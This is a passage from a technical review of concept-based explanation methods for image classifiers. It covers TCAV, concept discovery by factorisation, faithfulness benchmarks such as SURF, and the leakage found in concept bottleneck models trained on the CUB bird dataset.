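In another test they edited the concept out of the photographs, for example the grass around a golf ball, and measured how far its importance fell. They calculated importance with Visual-TCAV, a variant that measures the size of a concept's contribution as well as its sign. Importance fell by 0.031 on average with vectors from real images but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated images, which were therefore about half as sensitive to the concept's removal. The editing seems to have worked reasonably well, since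 larger falls in importance went with larger falls in the classifier's confidence (rank correlation 0.66).

The difference can reverse an explanation. The supplement to the 2026 framework lists TCAV scores for each concept, averaged over the four classifiers:

| Concept and class | Real images | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, zebra | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.617 |
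| Spotted, dalmatian | 0.939 | 0.921 | 0.420 | 0.387 |
| Woven, overskirt | 0.048 | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.054 |

With real images or Flux, spots raise the score for "dalmatian" in more than nine of ten photographs. With the other two generators, they do so in about four of ten. No generator is reliable for all three concepts.

All 41 concepts are everyday ones, and Astolfi and colleagues leave specialised domains to future work. Nobody has published a similar check for a concept like the shiny brown abdomen of *A. flavipes*. Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that many of their generated animals looked distorted but accepted this, arguing that a concept picture should convey the property and need not look like a real member of the class. CoProNN's score of 0.993 for *A. flavipes* shows that distorted pictures can still fall in the right region of feature space. Its lower scores for the other species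 could come from the classifier, the pictures or the competition between concepts, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

### Comparisons since 2024

Later studies have tested concept vectors against known answers on broad tasks, fine-grained tasks and synthetic images, but none of those described here again pairs a broad task with a fine-grained one.

On broad tasks, *FastCAV* (2025) computes concept vectors with a faster method and compares the resulting TCAV scores with those from the usual linear classifier. The scores differ little on ImageNet classes, and both methods rank "red" as the most important of four colours for ladybirds and fire engines. This agreement does not show that either method matches what the network does.

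For fine-grained tasks, *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses CUB's concept labels and the positions of 12 body parts to check whether a concept vector detects the right property and responds at the right place on the bird. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024) compares several explanation methods on flowers, cars and birds. It also includes a synthetic dataset with four colours as known concepts, where one class is red or yellow and the other is green or blue.

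Synthetic data let the researcher decide which concepts define a class. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) scored TCAV with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most true concepts and reports few false ones. Across layers, F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.10 on a task with handwritten digits and from 0.32 to 0.34 on a task with geometric shapes. Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a different way to compute concept vectors and measured how closely various kinds of vector align with a concept's true direction. Their datasets include FunnyBirds (images of artificial birds), X-rays of children's hands, and photographs of skin lesions.

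Ecologists have begun to use the same tools for questions where no list of true concepts exists. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies TCAV to networks that use landscape images to predict whether a group of insects, such as stoneflies, lives in a place. The paper ranks landscape concepts such as roads by training each concept against every other and counting how often it gets the higher score. The ranking compares concepts within one explanation method, so it cannot show whether another method would explain the predictions better.

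## Checking discovered concepts against the classifier's output

TCAV, IBD and CoProNN need someone to supply the concepts. Other post-hoc methods, such as ICE, find concepts by searching a network's feature vectors for recurring patterns. Because nobody knows in advance which concepts are right, researchers compare the explanation with the classifier's output. In a faithful explanation, the concepts and their importance scores together account for the class scores.

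### Discovery as factorisation

Suppose a matrix $A$ has one row for each image region and one column for each number in the feature vectors. Most discovery methods approximate it by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx UW^\top, \qquad \text{minimising } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one region contains. Each method chooses $U$ and $W$ to minimise half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and their approximations. The methods differ mainly in their constraints (*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, 2024). Clustering allows each region only one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either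 matrix, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts can be active at once.

Here is a made-up example of NMF with three regions, three features and two concepts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&4\\0&6&2\\1&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first region contains two units of the first concept, the second contains two units of the second concept, and the third contains one unit of each. Clustering would have to assign the third region to one concept or the other.

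If the final layer's weights for a class are $(3, 1, -1)$, one unit of the first concept adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the class score, and one unit of the second adds 3 − 1 = 2. The regions contain one unit of each concept on average, so the concepts contribute 1 and 2. The class score is their sum, 3, plus the constant $b_c$.

### ACE

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which starts from a trained classifier and about 50 images of one class. A segmentation algorithm divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. ACE enlarges every segment to the network's input size, computes its feature vector and groups the vectors by k-means. It then discards outliers, treats each remaining cluster as a concept and uses the concept's TCAV score as its importance.

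ACE, applied to an ImageNet classifier, ranked the players' jerseys, not the ball, as the most important concept for "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training images of the class and saw a jersey in 48. A person listing the true concepts of a basketball would probably have left jerseys out.

They also scattered segments of each class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, including "zebra", the classifier recognised more than 80% of these images. Loose pieces of texture are therefore enough to identify some broad classes, but might not distinguish two species that have the same textures in different places.

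### ICE and CRAFT

An enlarged segment looks unlike the classifier's training images. ICE avoids this by factorising the feature vectors of regions in whole images. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) recommend NMF for this step and apply it to the images of one class at a time. At the last feature map, a concept's importance is the product of its vector and the class weights, as in the example above. The part of $A$ that the factorisation misses is an unnamed residual, as in IBD.

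CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), applies NMF to the feature vectors of image crops. It uses the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, since the aim is to explain the classifier. Later layers tend to blend the concepts of a class, so when a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their features again at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts.

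CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, recomputes the class score $Y$, and repeats this many times. The importance of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except $M_i$. The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept $i$ varies. With the contributions of 1 and 2 from the example, the indices are $1^2/(1^2+2^2) = 0.2$ and $2^2/(1^2+2^2) = 0.8$. They put the concepts in the right order, but they do not add up to the class score. A contribution of −2 would also give 0.8, so the index does not show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

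### MCD and HU-MCD

A single direction may be too narrow to represent a concept such as "wheel", which varies in appearance. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, meaning all combinations of several directions. MCD writes each region's feature vector as a combination of as few others as possible and groups vectors that can be built from one another. PCA then finds the main directions of each group. A residual subspace holds everything outside the concepts.

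The image's average feature vector splits into one part $\bar z^{\,l}$ for each concept $l$ and a residual part $\bar z^{\perp}$, which splits the class score too:

$$w_c \cdot \bar z = \sum_l w_c \cdot \bar z^{\,l} + w_c \cdot \bar z^{\perp}$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept, much as in IBD. MCD also measures how much of the class weight vector the concepts cover:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_c^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w_c\rVert^2}$$

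Here $w_c^{\perp}$ is the part of $w_c$ in the residual subspace. For the weights $(3, 1, -1)$ and concepts that cover only the first two features, $\eta$ is $1 - 1/11 \approx 0.91$. In their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts so that $\eta$ reached 0.5, which leaves half of the weight vector's squared length in the residual subspace.

HU-MCD changes how MCD finds concepts, to make them easier to recognise. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) cut 400 images per class into segments with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. To process a segment, they pass its mask through the network along with the image and discard values that depend only on hidden pixels. They group feature vectors and calculate importance as in MCD.

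### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy feature vectors through a layer in which few units are active. Its encoder computes an activation for each of many concepts. In the Top-K version, all but the $k$ largest activations become zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its concept vector and sums the results. Training minimises the squared difference between the original feature vector and this sum. At the last layer, a concept's contribution to a class score is its activation times the dot product of its vector and the class weights.

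Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on images of all classes, so the classes share one set of concepts. ICE, CRAFT and MCD normally find a separate set for each class.

A small reconstruction error does not guarantee good concepts. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the concepts found by sparse autoencoders matched the labelled objects in ADE20K better than those from older methods such as PCA, although the methods reconstructed the feature vectors about equally well.

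### Deleting concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two tests from research on heat maps. Deletion removes concepts from an image, starting with the most important, and measures how fast the class score or the accuracy falls. Insertion starts with an empty image and adds the concepts in the same order. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the classifier reached about 80% of its original accuracy with only ACE's top five concepts. Removing those concepts led it to mislabel more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

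Vielhaben and colleagues ran the deletion test on ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra and container ship, and filled the deleted regions using the surrounding pixels. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE or a k-means version of MCD. With PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept because the method had found only one relevant concept. On the same ten classes, Grobrügge and colleagues found that HU-MCD beat MCD and ACE at deletion. At insertion, its lead over MCD was smaller, and ACE did little better than chance.

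A steep curve doesn't always mean the explanation is good. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method that treats the whole object as one concept would produce the steepest curve, but would explain no more than a heat map does.

The edited images are also unrealistic, and Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs. If the score falls when a grey patch covers a bird's head, the head may have mattered, or the network may handle grey patches badly. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on edited images, but the shape of the removed area can still reveal the class, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes in its review of deletion tests. For example, if a species has a distinctive beak, a beak-shaped patch still shows the beak's outline.

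Fel and colleagues delete concepts from the features instead of the image. They set a concept's amount in $U$ to zero, rebuild the feature vectors and recompute the class score. Ranking concepts by Sobol index gave steeper curves than ranking them by TCAV score. Deleting concepts from the features avoids patches, but concept vectors can overlap, so a trace of a deleted concept can remain. In the numerical example, removing the first concept from the average vector (1, 3, 3) leaves (0, 3, 1), and the dot product with the first concept vector falls from 7 to 2, not to 0.

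Kumar and Ahuja reject all deletion tests, including those on features. Their point about unpredictable behaviour applies less to deletions just before the final layer, because that layer is linear. Deleting a concept there lowers the class score by exactly the concept's contribution.

Fine-grained tasks probably make deletion curves harder to interpret. When two species have nearly equal scores, a small disturbance can change the label, so accuracy may fall quickly whichever concept is removed first. Comparing the curve with one for concepts removed in random order, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, would show how much of the fall is due to the ranking.

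### Rebuilding the class scores

The other kind of test does not change the image. It uses a surrogate, a function that rebuilds the class scores from the concepts, and compares the result with the classifier's own scores. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the feature vector and applies the classifier's original final layer. ConceptSHAP, which finds one set of concepts for all classes, trains a small neural network to rebuild the feature vector.

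Even a close reconstruction of the features can change the prediction. If the rebuilt vector is off by $\delta$, the class score is off by $w_c \cdot \delta$, which is large if the class weights are large in that direction. NMF also tends to capture the directions in which features vary most, which are not necessarily those that separate the classes. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and fed features rebuilt by different methods into the network's final layer. With CRAFT's features, only 40% of the images of trains were still classified correctly.

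The paper's own method, FACE, adds a penalty to NMF for changing the class probabilities. None of the network's predicted labels changed when it used FACE's features. Because the penalty is closely related to what this test measures, the result shows that the optimisation works, but not that people would find the concepts informative.

Kumar and Ahuja object to the earlier surrogates because they ignore the importance scores shown to the user and do calculations that no user could follow. The accompanying measures also check only one class per image. Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), is a weighted sum:

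$$\hat s_c = \sum_{k} \alpha_{c,k}\, P_k(\bar z; V_c)$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of concept vectors for class $c$, $P_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ that the method finds in the image, and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the concept's importance. SURF has two error measures, which average over $N$ images and cover all $C$ classes:

$$E_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}|s_c - \hat s_c|, \qquad E_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}|p_c - \hat p_c|$$

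The $p_c$ are the class probabilities computed from the classifier's scores, and the $\hat p_c$ are those computed from the surrogate's scores. If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability error is ½ (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3. The error is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum of 1 when no class has a nonzero probability in both.

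To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 mostly everyday categories. The perfect explanation used each class's own weight vector as its only concept. They then randomised the importance scores, and finally the concept vectors as well. A sound measure should give rising errors. These are the probability errors with each surrogate:

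| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance scores | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random scores and concept vectors | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF passes. Its score of zero for the perfect explanation is guaranteed, because that explanation is the final layer written in the form of SURF's surrogate. ICE's surrogate does not use importance scores, so randomizing them has no effect, but it can still test concept vectors. ConceptSHAP's surrogate fails more seriously, because it gives a random explanation a far better score than a perfect one.

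### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class, or 505 in total. The sparse autoencoder also had 505 concepts, of which five could be active at once. CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA. "Same label" is the share of images for which the surrogate's top class matches the classifier's. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the check above, which had one concept per class.

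| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the classifier. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all have larger score errors than the random explanation, and CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as the random explanation's. But the ICE and CRAFT surrogates still rank the classifier's label first for most images, even though they get the sizes of the scores wrong.

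CRAFT's importance scores are probably part of the reason. They are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, so using them as weights cannot be expected to give scores of the right size. In the numerical example, they would give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 instead of 3. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set each importance score to the product of the class weights and the concept's basis vector, which is the natural weight for a linear surrogate. Some of MCD's lead over CRAFT may therefore come from the units of the scores rather than from better concepts.

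The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Bhusal and colleagues found that CRAFT did better than ICE in a deletion test on ImageNet. ICE does much better than CRAFT on SURF's probability error, but CRAFT does slightly better on SURF's score error.

The ranking of the methods depends on the choice of network. On Caltech-101 with InceptionV3, the probability errors are 0.226 for the sparse autoencoder, 0.327 for MCD and 0.595 for ICE. With VGG11, an older network, they are 0.567, 0.738 and 0.616, so ICE has a lower error than MCD on the same task. The ranking also depends on the number of concepts, since HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD only when both use few concepts.

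The best-performing method changed when Kumar and Ahuja moved to CelebA, where a MobileNetV2 predicts which attributes a face has. MCD had a score error of 2.83 and an attribute accuracy of 96.6%, against 3.16 and 81.9% for the sparse autoencoder. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each attribute rather than choosing between similar classes, so this is not a fine-grained task in the usual sense, even though all the images show faces. The architecture changed along with the task, so the reason for the new order is unclear.

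### What separate concepts imply for similar classes

Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the large errors. First, several methods rely on a residual that they cannot show to the user, or do not aim to reproduce the class scores. Second, most methods find a class's concepts only on images of that class. SURF uses those concepts to compute the class's score for every image, such as the zebra score of a photograph of a piano, but the concepts may describe images of other classes badly.

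Their explanation suggests that on fine-grained tasks the score error should fall as classes become more similar, though they did not test this inference. Let $\hat z_A$ be the image's feature vector as rebuilt from the concepts of class A, and $\hat z_B$ the same for class B. With suitable importance scores, the error in the score of A is $e_A = w_A \cdot (\bar z - \hat z_A)$. If the classes are two similar bees, the concepts of A describe much of what is visible in an image of B, so $e_A$ should be smaller than for unrelated classes.

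The surrogate's label, however, depends on the difference between the scores, and the error in that difference is

$$e_A - e_B = w_A\cdot(\bar z - \hat z_A) - w_B\cdot(\bar z - \hat z_B)$$

Suppose the classifier scores species A at 10.0 and species B at 9.8, and the surrogate underestimates these scores by 0.5 and 0.1. The surrogate then gives 9.5 and 9.7, so it picks B instead of A. If the classifier's scores were 10 and 2, the same errors would not change the label. Label agreement could therefore get worse on a fine-grained task even as the score error shrinks.

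Methods with shared concepts have an advantage here. They rebuild the feature vector only once, so $\hat z_A$ and $\hat z_B$ are the same vector $\hat z$ and the error becomes

$$e_A - e_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot(\bar z - \hat z)$$

Whatever the two weight vectors have in common cancels out. On this reasoning, a sparse autoencoder should keep or extend its lead over ICE and MCD when the classes are similar. But it could lose that lead if the final layer separates close species by putting large weights on small differences. Dropping features that vary so little adds little to the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so all five active concepts may represent what the species share. Running SURF on the sets of similar and dissimilar classes that Cui and colleagues drew from single datasets would test both predictions.

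### A faithfulness test that includes birds

SURF has no fine-grained dataset. The deletion tests of MCD and HU-MCD use ten everyday ImageNet classes, and Grobrügge and colleagues name finer-grained classes as future work. FACE was tested on ImageNet, everyday scenes and faces.

Zhang and colleagues tested the faithfulness of clustering, PCA and NMF on a broad dataset (all 1,000 ImageNet classes) and a fine-grained one (all 200 CUB species), with a ResNet-50 for each dataset and between 5 and 50 concepts per class. They rebuilt the features from the concepts, applied the original final layer, and measured how often the label stayed the same and how much the true class's score changed. They report that on both datasets PCA was the most faithful, NMF was close behind, and clustering was last. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the original features with those rebuilt by PCA or NMF reduced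 accuracy by 2–5%.

In this case the ranking carried over from a broad task to a fine-grained one, but the test compared only three ways of factorising features within one framework. PCA has a built-in advantage because it gives the smallest squared reconstruction error for a given number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues fitted the concepts to one class at a time and checked only the true class's score or the label among five candidates. They did not test whether the concepts of one species give the right score for images of another, which is where Kumar and Ahuja found much of the error.

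PCA's first place also depends on the kind of test. In Vielhaben and colleagues' deletion test, PCA was among the worst methods because it found only one relevant concept. On broad tasks alone, PCA's rank changes more between reconstruction and deletion tests than it does between ImageNet and CUB in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Other studies of discovered concepts on CUB measured something else. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) compared directions found in a bird classifier with CUB's attributes. This tests whether the directions match human descriptions, not whether they account for the classifier's predictions. *FaCT* (2025) built sparse autoencoders into a CUB classifier. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and concept consistency at the last block of layers rose from 0.32 to 0.58. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on CUB and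 two datasets of everyday objects, but for concept bottleneck models.

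## Concept bottleneck models and the bird dataset

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from concept scores, so the scores and their weights fully determine the label. The weak point is how the model computes the scores from the image, because a score named "red wing" may depend on something other than the colour of the wing. Most tests of this use the CUB bird dataset, because it has concept labels for individual images and the positions of body parts.

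### From image to concepts to class

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the model as a chain of two functions:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The function $g$ turns the image $x$ into one score per concept, and $f$ predicts the class from these scores alone. For CUB, $g$ is a neural network that predicts 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and $f$ is a linear layer. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight for that class. If "orange tip" has a score of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for a species, it adds 1.8 to that species' score.

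Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the chain. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and $g$ learns separately. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ predicts. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count compared with errors in the class. These are the results on CUB:

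| Training | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The ordinary classifier has no concept scores, so its concept accuracy comes from linear classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained on its features afterwards.

The chain also lets a user correct the model. Someone who sees that the wing is black can overwrite the score for "red wing", and $f$ then computes a new label. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones, one group at a time (all wing colours, for example), and only where the part was visible. Species accuracy rose substantially, most of all with independent training, where $f$ had learned from true concepts. On knee X-rays, correcting a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ made it slightly worse,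 because its scores didn't match the concepts closely enough. Koh and colleagues call the CUB results optimistic, since the simulated user never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same true concepts.

A bottleneck can also make a classifier more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of place in training and shuffling the pairings for the test. The ordinary classifier's test accuracy was 37.3%, compared with 50–52% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

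### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Few datasets have concept labels, so later variants get their concepts from other sources. A post-hoc bottleneck learns its concept vectors from example images, much as TCAV does. A concept's score is the dot product of its vector and the image's feature vector, and a new linear layer maps the scores to classes. The method needs around a hundred example images per concept, but it doesn't need concept labels for every training image.

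LF-CBM, introduced in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), doesn't need example images either. The language model GPT-3 lists visual features for each class, and a filter removes unsuitable ones. CLIP, a pair of networks, then turns images and concept texts into vectors that are similar when the text fits the image. LF-CBM trains a concept layer on a frozen backbone so that each concept's score follows this similarity. A final linear layer with few nonzero weights predicts the class. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that such scores can only be as reliable as CLIP.

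The source of the concepts matters more for fine-grained classes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* also tested ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday words, as a source of concepts. ConceptNet did almost as well as GPT-3 on the broad datasets but failed completely on CUB because it has no entries for names such as "Groove billed Ani".

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's similarities with boxes in the image. A language model again lists concepts for each class. For every training image, VLG-CBM gives the concepts of the image's class to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. A concept counts as present if the detector finds a box for it with enough confidence. The concept layer learns from these labels and from crops of single boxes, each labelled only with that box's concept.

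At the confidence threshold that Srivastava and colleagues used, the detector found 97% of the concepts that CUB's labels mark as present, but only 72% of its detections were correct. The detector's confidence barely separated right detections from wrong ones, since raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 cut the share of concepts found from 99% to 87% but left the share of correct detections at 71–72%.

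### Counting the concepts that a model uses

Class accuracy is the share of images with the right label, and concept accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no answers about concepts. Both measures can be misleading. Because most concepts are absent from most birds, a model that nearly always answers "absent" can have a concept accuracy of about 79% on CUB. A model with meaningless concepts can also have high class accuracy.

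To see why, take two features $z_1$ and $z_2$ and two arbitrary "concepts", $a = z_1 + 2z_2$ and $b = 3z_1 + z_2$. If a class has the score $5z_1$, a linear layer can compute it as $2b - a$, whatever names $a$ and $b$ have. Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. With $d$ features and $k$ random concepts, the expected squared error in rebuilding a class score with weight vector $w$ satisfies

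$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \;\text{ for } k<d, \qquad E(k)=0 \;\text{ for } k\ge d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so 512 random concepts lose nothing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found the same pattern in practice. On CUB, on CIFAR-10 and on a third dataset, Elements, post-hoc bottlenecks were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with equally many random directions.

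Srivastava and colleagues therefore limit how many concepts each class can use. Their number of effective concepts is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{w_{cj}\neq 0\}$$

If one class uses four concepts and another uses six, NEC is 5. The table gives class accuracy in percent at NEC = 5. LaBo and LM4CV also use concepts from a language model, and both work only with CLIP as the backbone.

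| Method | CUB, CLIP backbone | ImageNet, CLIP backbone | CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 25.4 | 18.0 | 68.9 | 41.5 |
| LM4CV | 3.6 | 3.8 | – | – |
| LaBo | 42.0 | 24.3 | – | – |
| LF-CBM | 31.4 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 60.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4 | 59.7 | 75.8 | 73.2 |

VLG-CBM ranks first on every dataset, but the order of the other methods changes between the two tasks. With the CLIP backbone, LaBo beats LF-CBM on CUB, but LF-CBM beats LaBo by a wide margin on ImageNet. LF-CBM also beats LaBo on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The number of classes alone is unlikely to explain the change, because CUB has 200 classes, more than CIFAR-100's 100 and fewer than ImageNet's 1,000. The concept lists and the images also differ, and LaBo wasn't designed for a sparse final layer, which Srivastava and colleagues added for the comparison.

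The limit also works less well with a backbone trained on bird images. With that backbone, random concepts reach 68.9% accuracy, well above LF-CBM, probably because the features already separate the species so well that a few random directions are enough to classify them. On Places365, random concepts reach only 17.6%, compared with 41.8% for VLG-CBM.

Without such a limit, an explanation that lists the top five concepts can leave out much of the evidence. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species on CUB, 49% of LF-CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of predictions changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with NEC = 5.

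*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reports similar figures for its own model, 72.4% on CUB with 20 concepts and 77.8% on CIFAR-100 with 10. It counts the concepts active in an average image rather than the nonzero weights per class, so these figures shouldn't be ranked with the others.

### When concept labels become a code

Koh and colleagues found the crowd workers' labels too noisy to use directly (one worker may call a belly red and another rufous), so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even if its wings are out of view. They then kept the 112 of 312 concepts that were present in at least ten species.

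Saralajew and colleagues found that these species labels agree with the workers' labels for single images on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of raises agreement to just 84%, so doubtful answers are not the main cause of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) notes that males, females and young birds can look different. A majority vote erases the less common appearance.

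Labels shared by a whole species also allow a shortcut. Eight yes-or-no concepts are enough to give each of 200 species its own combination:

$$2^7 = 128 < 200 \le 256 = 2^8$$

The standard set has 112 concepts, which allow about $5 \times 10^{33}$ different lists of binary labels, and every species has its own list. The list can therefore serve as a code for the species, just as 10001001 could for species number 137. A network that recognises the species by any means, even by the background, can output that species' list and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining features such as the wings. With per-image labels, two birds of one species can have different lists, so recognising the species is no longer enough to get every concept right.

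Saralajew and colleagues tested how closely a model's outputs resemble such a code. They used a concept embedding model (CEM), a variant that passes a vector for each concept, instead of a single score, to the final layer. They turned its concept scores into yes-or-no answers and found the species whose list matched them most closely. On average, the answers differed from the nearest list in 4 of 112 concepts. That list belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the images.

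### The audit of CUB

Saralajew and colleagues examined where the accuracy of these models comes from. They first trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' concept labels for each image, without the image itself. The best reached 37.5%, whereas published concept bottleneck models reach 70% or more. A model could legitimately exceed 37.5%, because the workers' labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label for "yellow wing" omits the shade of yellow, which a network could use. But the gap is large enough to ask what other information the models' concept scores contain.

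Leakage can occur when the final layer uses information outside the concept scores, or when the scores themselves contain more class information than their names express. To separate the two, Saralajew and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from its concept scores alone. The CEM's own accuracy was 76.9%, while the classifier trained on its scores reached 69.7%. With per-image training labels, the gap was larger, with accuracies of 67.5% and 52.2%. A classifier that used the CEM's internal vectors recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy, so the extra information was in those vectors, which a user reading the scores cannot see.

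An ordinary, jointly trained bottleneck model showed a smaller gap, 72.6% against 69.0%. With per-image labels, its scores still gave 57.2%, about 20 points more than the true per-image concepts did. In this model, most of the extra information is in the scores themselves.

The audit then varied how the scores are computed. Unlike a ResNet, a BagNet restricts each feature to a small square patch. With species labels and training on concepts only, the results were:

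| Backbone | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry about as much class information as the true concepts. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ResNet-50's scores comes from beyond the local patch. They acknowledge that BagNets differ from a ResNet-50 in more than patch size, so some of the drop in class information may have another cause. Concept accuracy also falls. With 9-pixel patches, it is below the roughly 79% that a model can get by nearly always answering "absent", so that network leaks less class information but also detects concepts poorly.

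Joint training increased leakage. With 33-pixel patches, adding the class loss raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already tested models with a single concept and found that independent and sequential models predicted the class about as well as a predictor given the true concept. Joint training, by contrast, rewards encoding the class directly in the concept layer.

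The length of the feature vector also affected the concept scores. Each score is a dot product, so a longer vector can raise many scores at once without pointing more towards any concept. In a standard model, differences in vector length accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. Removing these differences cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

### Where the evidence lies

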